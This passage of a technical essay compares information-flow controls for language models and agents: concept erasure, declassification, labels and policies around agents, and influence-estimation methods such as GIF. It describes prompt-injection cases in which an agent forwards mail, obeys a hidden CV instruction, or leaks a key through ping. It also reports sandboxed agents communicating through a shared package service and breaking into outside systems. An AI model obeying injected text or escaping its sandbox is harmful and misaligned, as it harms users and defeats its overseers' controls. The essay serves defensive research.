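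The network can do slightly better if it also reads S. Of 100 people with S = 1, about 90 have P = 1. The network could output 1 for a random 50 of those 90 and 0 for everyone else, and do the reverse for people with S = 0. It would then output 1 for half of each group and match P for 60% of people, the best possible result. But this network violates noninterference, because it uses S to compute an output that doesn't reveal S.

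Real variables usually contain some information unrelated to the secret, so the loss is smaller. The length of a credit history helps predict whether someone will repay a loan, but it also reveals age. Sharma suggests trimming its values instead of dropping it, which would keep it somewhat useful to the lender while making it a weaker proxy for age.

He and colleagues measured the loss on 19,237 chest x-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They imagined a hospital that shares a model's activations so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, because the tube reveals their treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and in these data 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

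Suppose that a linear score for collapsed lungs averages m for images without a collapsed lung and m + d for images with one, whether or not there is a tube. The score then averages m + 0.88d over images with a tube and m + 0.11d over the others. LEACE makes these two averages equal for every linear score, so d must be 0 and the score is useless. After LEACE, a linear score can be useful only if it depends on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which is the kind of leak the hospital wanted to remove.

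He and colleagues therefore changed the method to equalise the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. This hides the tube from linear predictors that know the diagnosis, but leaves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals. The table gives the AUROC for each version:

| | Original activations | LEACE | Separate edit for each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
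| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, best attacker that knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The separate edit recovered most of the accuracy that linear predictors had lost under LEACE, and it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. Neither method hid the tube from neural networks. The chest tube result is less certain for patients without a collapsed lung, because each test set contained only 34 such patients with a tube.

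A common check, comparing what an attacker can predict from the activations alone with what the diagnosis alone predicts, would have missed the leak. After LEACE, the attacker with only the activations predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. But the attacker that also knew the diagnosis could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube.

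### Choosing between the two guarantees

Noninterference is the right guarantee for certifying that a model did not use a passage. An exact attention barrier can provide this guarantee even if the passage resembles permitted text. But the answer may still contain facts that appear in both the passage and the permitted text, just as a model may learn a restricted ability from permitted training data.

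If no one is to learn a fact from the output, the output must be statistically independent of that fact. Unlike noninterference, statistical independence depends on the population. If P matched S only half the time, the network that outputs P would reveal nothing about S, even with the same weights. So a test result from last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.

What an output reveals also depends on what the observer already knows, as with the coin flip K and the diagnosis. He and colleagues recommend testing with nonlinear attackers that are given the permitted facts. They suggest two options where such attackers are a realistic threat: erasure methods that also block nonlinear predictors, or controls outside the activations, such as restricting who gets access.

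Hiding one fact may also leave a narrower one exposed. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that sorts people into groups that reveal nothing about who has HIV. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people have HIV and 200 of those have AIDS. If one group contains the 200 people with AIDS and 1,800 people without HIV, it includes 20% of the people with HIV and 20% of those without, so membership reveals nothing about HIV. But the advertiser could exclude everyone with AIDS by refusing to deal with that group.

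A lender may have to answer both kinds of question. Sharma explains that US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment (using a protected attribute or a proxy for it to make decisions) from disparate impact (unequal outcomes between groups). A computation graph can show that the model never receives an applicant's race, but the lender has to compare the model's decisions to find out whether they still differ by race.

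## Is it better to restrict information inside the model or in the software around it?

The choice depends mostly on whether a good answer needs the restricted text. A barrier inside the model can make it provable that the model did not use a text, but the model then gets no benefit from that text. Software around the model can let it read the text and then limit what it does next, but usually has to treat everything the model writes as possibly dependent on everything it read.

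Many useful answers need the restricted text, and strict noninterference forbids all of them. It even forbids a password checker, because letting someone in reveals something about the password. Designers of concept models face a similar conflict when they allow some leakage to improve accuracy.

### Exceptions to noninterference

Security engineers handle this conflict with declassification, the deliberate release of restricted data. Its counterpart for integrity is endorsement, which lets a program treat certain untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. *Declassification: Dimensions and Principles* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) sorts releases by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A company might let its head of personnel (who) publish average salaries but not individual ones (what), through one reporting program (where), after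 the accounts close (when).

An exception is dangerous if an attacker can steer it. Suppose the reporting program gives the average salary of any group of ten or more employees. An attacker asks about ten people and gets 50,000, then adds an eleventh person and gets 51,000. The eleventh person must earn

11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000

Both answers were permitted averages, but the attacker chose the groups so that the two averages together revealed one person's salary. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers studied in 2001, is meant to prevent this by stopping untrusted data from influencing what a program releases.

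Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, argue that the usual way of satisfying this rule is too weak. Their example is a password checker, which compares a user's guess with the stored password and releases a yes or no. The guess is untrusted, so a programmer would normally endorse it before the comparison, and the rule would then allow the release. But endorsing the guess doesn't stop an attacker from guessing again, and 10,000 guesses are enough to find any four-digit code.

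Gouni and colleagues instead attach a restriction to the released answer that forbids using it in any computation that depends on untrusted data. Only a function that limits the rate of guesses can remove the restriction. At five guesses a day, trying every four-digit code would take 2,000 days. If part of the program combines the answer with untrusted data without going through this function, the theorem guarantees that the rest of the program behaves the same whatever the answer is.

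Programmers had generally assumed that such exceptions require a weaker form of noninterference. Gouni and colleagues keep the full form by hiding the exceptions inside modules. A module defines a label and exports a few functions, which are the only way for the rest of the program to remove it. They take those functions as given and prove that the rest of the program adds no further flow. Their noninterference theorem compares two runs, as ordinary noninterference does, whereas earlier definitions of robust declassification needed four. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the results.

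The theorem can't show whether five guesses a day is a sensible limit. It applies to programs written in a language whose types carry the labels. A trained network has no such types, so this method suits the software around a model better than the model itself.

### Labels around an agent

An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, for example to read mail, search the web or send messages. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then proposes the next one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, add labels to this loop:

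1. Each tool result gets two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it.
2. When the software adds the result to the conversation, the conversation's label becomes the combination of its old label and the new one. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text based on both.
3. The model reads the conversation and proposes an action. The action gets the label of the whole conversation, because the software can't tell which parts the model used.
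4. Before running a tool, the software checks the action's labels against a policy and stops the agent if the action breaks it.

One policy allows an action with consequences only if its label is trusted. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything the message is based on. Neither policy depends on the model recognising an attack.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, the conversation is untrusted, so the software blocks the forwarding, but it also blocks the summary the user asked for.

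Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to recover such tasks. When a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. The table shows how this works for three tasks:

| Task | What the planning model needs | How FIDES handles it |
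|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails to a colleague | The variable's name | The software inserts the emails into the message |
| Summarise the emails and send the summary | The variable's name | A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary into a new variable |
| Complete the tasks due today on a to-do list | Some of the list's contents | The planning model reads the contents, or gets a restricted answer about them |

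In the first two tasks, the untrusted text never enters the planning model's prompt, so it can't affect which tool the model picks or who receives the message. The policy does allow the text to affect the message itself, so an attacker could still make the summary false, although it would go to the right person.

For the third task, the planning model may have to read the list, which makes the conversation untrusted. FIDES can reduce this problem by having the second model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The format becomes part of the label, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because it carries at most one bit. Accepting such an answer is a form of endorsement with limited capacity.

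The limit applies to each answer, though. In a lattice, combining a label with itself gives the same label, so 20 yes-or-no answers together still have the label "yes or no", even though they can carry 20 bits. A policy meant to limit the total information would also have to count the answers.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy rather than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers data that the agent copies or computes with, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent books one meeting room when a confidential contract mentions a merger and another room when it doesn't, the booking reveals the merger even though it includes no text from the contract. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

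In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents do office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason. With the checks turned off, the hidden variables and second model reduced its usefulness by 6.3%. These models are now old, but the protection comes from the policy checks and does not depend on the model's skill.

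CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. A model writes the plan, and a program called an interpreter executes it step by step and enforces the policy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes the purpose as isolating control flow (which steps run) from data flow (the values that pass between them). This separation makes the agent less flexible, which is a drawback because some tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something new.

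A later comparison shows how labels can be both too broad and too narrow. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES against its own system, NeuroTaint, which tries to follow untrusted data through the model as well as the software around it. The table shows three groups of test cases:

| Test cases | Number | Flagged by FIDES | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data affected an action through a choice | 40 | 17 | 37 |
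| No untrusted data reached the action | 140 | 94 | 1 |
| Sources covered overlapping topics, with no forbidden flow | 14 | 9 | 14 |

The 23 misses in the first row are implicit flows, which explicit secrecy does not cover. The 94 false alarms in the second row are to be expected when an action inherits labels from text that did not influence it. NeuroTaint did much better on both, but it raised a false alarm in every case in the third row. It infers influence from evidence instead of assuming it, so it can wrongly flag similar content as a flow.

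### How labels spread

Labels in such a system only become more restrictive. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls and the third returns an untrusted web page. If the agent adds the page to its conversation, the third call and all seven after it carry the label, even if the later calls have nothing to do with the page. Security researchers call this label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless designers find safe, automatic rules for declassification.

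Dividing the work among several agents helps, because each agent has its own conversation. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps by simulating tasks of 20 tool calls, without a language model. Some tools were marked as sensitive, and the study counted the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. An agent took on the label whenever sensitive data reached it, even if it only passed the data on to another agent.

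For each task, they compared several arrangements of five agents with an ideal one, which directly linked the pairs of agents that needed to exchange data and no others. With four sensitive tools, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls under the label by about 5 percentage points over the ideal arrangement. A ring, in which each agent could contact only its two neighbours, raised it by about 3 points. Linking every pair of agents did as well as the ideal, because no agent had to relay another's messages.

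Adding agents reduced the label's spread further but created more links to monitor. If every pair has a link, 5 agents need 10 links and 20 agents need 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, but the label still spread in the ideal arrangement because some steps of a task need the results of sensitive steps. Gregory and colleagues concluded that design alone can't solve the problem and that such systems need declassification. They counted labelled calls, so their results don't show how many tasks real agents would fail to complete.

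### Following labels through the model

The other way to reduce label creep is to find out which parts of a prompt affected the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as unsolved and argues that, for now, software can only give a model's output the combined labels of all its inputs. The labels soon become useless because every piece of data has all of them.

The position paper is nevertheless in favour of external control. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program, and enforcing policies on its actions from outside. For the labelling problem, it suggests three directions for research:

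- Replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information each source contributed.
- Remove or change an input and measure how the model's actions change.
- Study the model's internal workings closely enough to build a simpler program that behaves the same way and can carry labels.

A simple version of the second idea is to find the messages that influenced a response and then generate the response again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues attribute this method to Siddiqui and colleagues and note that the new response can have a less restrictive label. However, the choice of which messages to keep depends on all of them, so an omitted message can still influence the response through that choice, much as forbidden training data can through a router.

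*Sightline* (2026) also estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. The method was calibrated to have misses in about 5% of episodes. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo and had misses in 3.9% of episodes. This could make an agent far more usable, but the statistical guarantee covers only the average rate of misses, and an attacker would look for the episodes in which the method fails.

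### What GIF measures

*GIF*, the most mathematical of these attempts, proposes a method called Geometric Information Flow, which belongs to the first of the three directions. The method estimates how much a span of the prompt affects the next token by changing the span slightly.

GIF considers what would happen if small random amounts U were added to a span's embeddings, the numbers that first represent its tokens, while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The model then draws a next token Y. The flow from the span is the mutual information between the two:

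I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U)

If the change never affects the token's probabilities, the flow is zero.

Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF replaces the model with a Gaussian channel that responds to very small changes in the same way. A change to the embeddings can point in many directions, and some of them move the next token's probabilities more than others. Let λᵢ measure the sensitivity in direction i, and let τ be the variance of the random change. The capacity of the substitute channel is then

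GIF = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

This is the formula for a noisy neuron, added up over all the directions. A direction that doesn't affect the output contributes nothing.

The main theorem states that GIF is locally sound:

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ)

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero, so for small enough changes, GIF underestimates the flow by at most a negligible amount. A proof checked in Lean establishes this for any model that is smooth enough near the given prompt.

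GIF measures influence only locally, so it can be zero even when a larger change to the input would change the answer. Suppose a span has a single embedding value e, and the model's answer depends on it only through ReLU(e − 10). If e is 3, small changes have no effect and GIF is 0, but an attacker who replaced the span with one whose value is 12 would change the answer. Noninterference considers every possible replacement, while GIF considers only values very close to the current one. *GIF* presents a score of zero as a way to certify that nothing flowed, for example when an agent left a home address out of a public comment. That score shows that tiny changes in the address would not affect the output, but not that a different address would have produced the same comment.

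The software also estimates the sensitivities from a few random directions, because an exact calculation would take thousands of passes through the model. This makes the practical guarantee probabilistic as well as local.

GIF works fairly well as a detector. In one example, an applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeyed. GIF attributed 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

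A larger test used agents built on six models. For each tool call or other action, the researchers took the 50 tokens with the highest scores and counted how many belonged to a known attack or to private data. They then checked whether this share was higher in runs where the agent broke the rules. The table compares GIF with RTBAS, a method based on attention weights. The scores are AUROC, averaged over the six models:

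| Benchmark | What it tests | GIF | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Hidden instructions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Leaks of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

These scores overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because the test identified in advance which tokens were private or part of an attack. A real system would not have this information. It would also have to decide whether an influence is harmful, since most web pages influence an agent for good reasons. *GIF* leaves this decision to a second language model, which reads only the spans with the highest scores. The second model did about as well as when it read the whole transcript, or better, and on AgentDojo it needed as little as 27% of the tokens. But an attacker may be able to deceive this model too, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects language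 models as the final check.

### What each approach has to trust

An exact attention barrier and an external policy guarantee different things:

| | Exact barrier in the model | Labels and policies around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The output does not depend on the blocked text | Actions that break the policy do not run |
| Can the model use the text? | No | Yes |
| Trust in the trained weights | Not needed | Not needed to block actions |
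| Access to the model's computation | Needed | Not needed |
| What must be correct | The text's labels, the mask and every other route between positions | The labels, the policy and every route by which the agent can act |

Restricting information in the software around the model is easier to adopt, since it works even with a model that a company can reach only over the internet. But its guarantee holds only if the software's list of routes includes every way information can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code, a programming agent that needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers. The list left out `ping`, which checks whether a server is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and use `ping` to send it out as part of a server's name.

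A more serious failure happened in 2026, when OpenAI was running agents in isolated environments with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The environments shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate with one another and to reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. Kemmerer's matrix was designed to find shared resources like this service, which one program can write and another can read.

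*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that these failures came from incomplete implementations and don't show that external control is impossible. That is a fair defence, and an internal barrier can also fail through an overlooked route, such as a recurrent state. However, a model's computation graph is fixed while the model runs, and software can read it from a file. An agent's surroundings include services that other people build and change, so it is much harder to list every route.

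Data from customers who share a batch should be kept separate inside the model. Software that treated the model as opaque would have to assume that every answer depended on every customer's request. If customers may read only their own data, the software would then have to withhold every answer, because each one might contain someone else's data. A proof about the computation graph shows that each answer depends on only one customer's request.

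External control suits an assistant that reads incoming mail and drafts replies. The model has to use the mail, so a barrier inside the model would keep it from drafting useful replies. A policy in the surrounding software can let the mail influence the wording of a reply but require the recipient to come from the user's instructions.

A company that runs such assistants for many customers on shared hardware needs both the proof and the labels. The proof guarantees that customers' data stays separate within a batch, and the labels limit what each customer's mail can make the assistant do. The proof also makes the labels more precise, because the software can label an answer based on one customer's data instead of everyone's.

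An exact attention barrier can reduce label creep in the same way. If no position outside a confidential paragraph can read it, directly or indirectly, the software can leave the paragraph's label off the answer without declassifying anything. Learned gates don't justify leaving the label off, because they only weaken the paragraph's influence. The barrier also has to stay in place for the whole conversation. If the model reads the paragraph in one step and writes a note about it, the note needs the paragraph's label in every later step.
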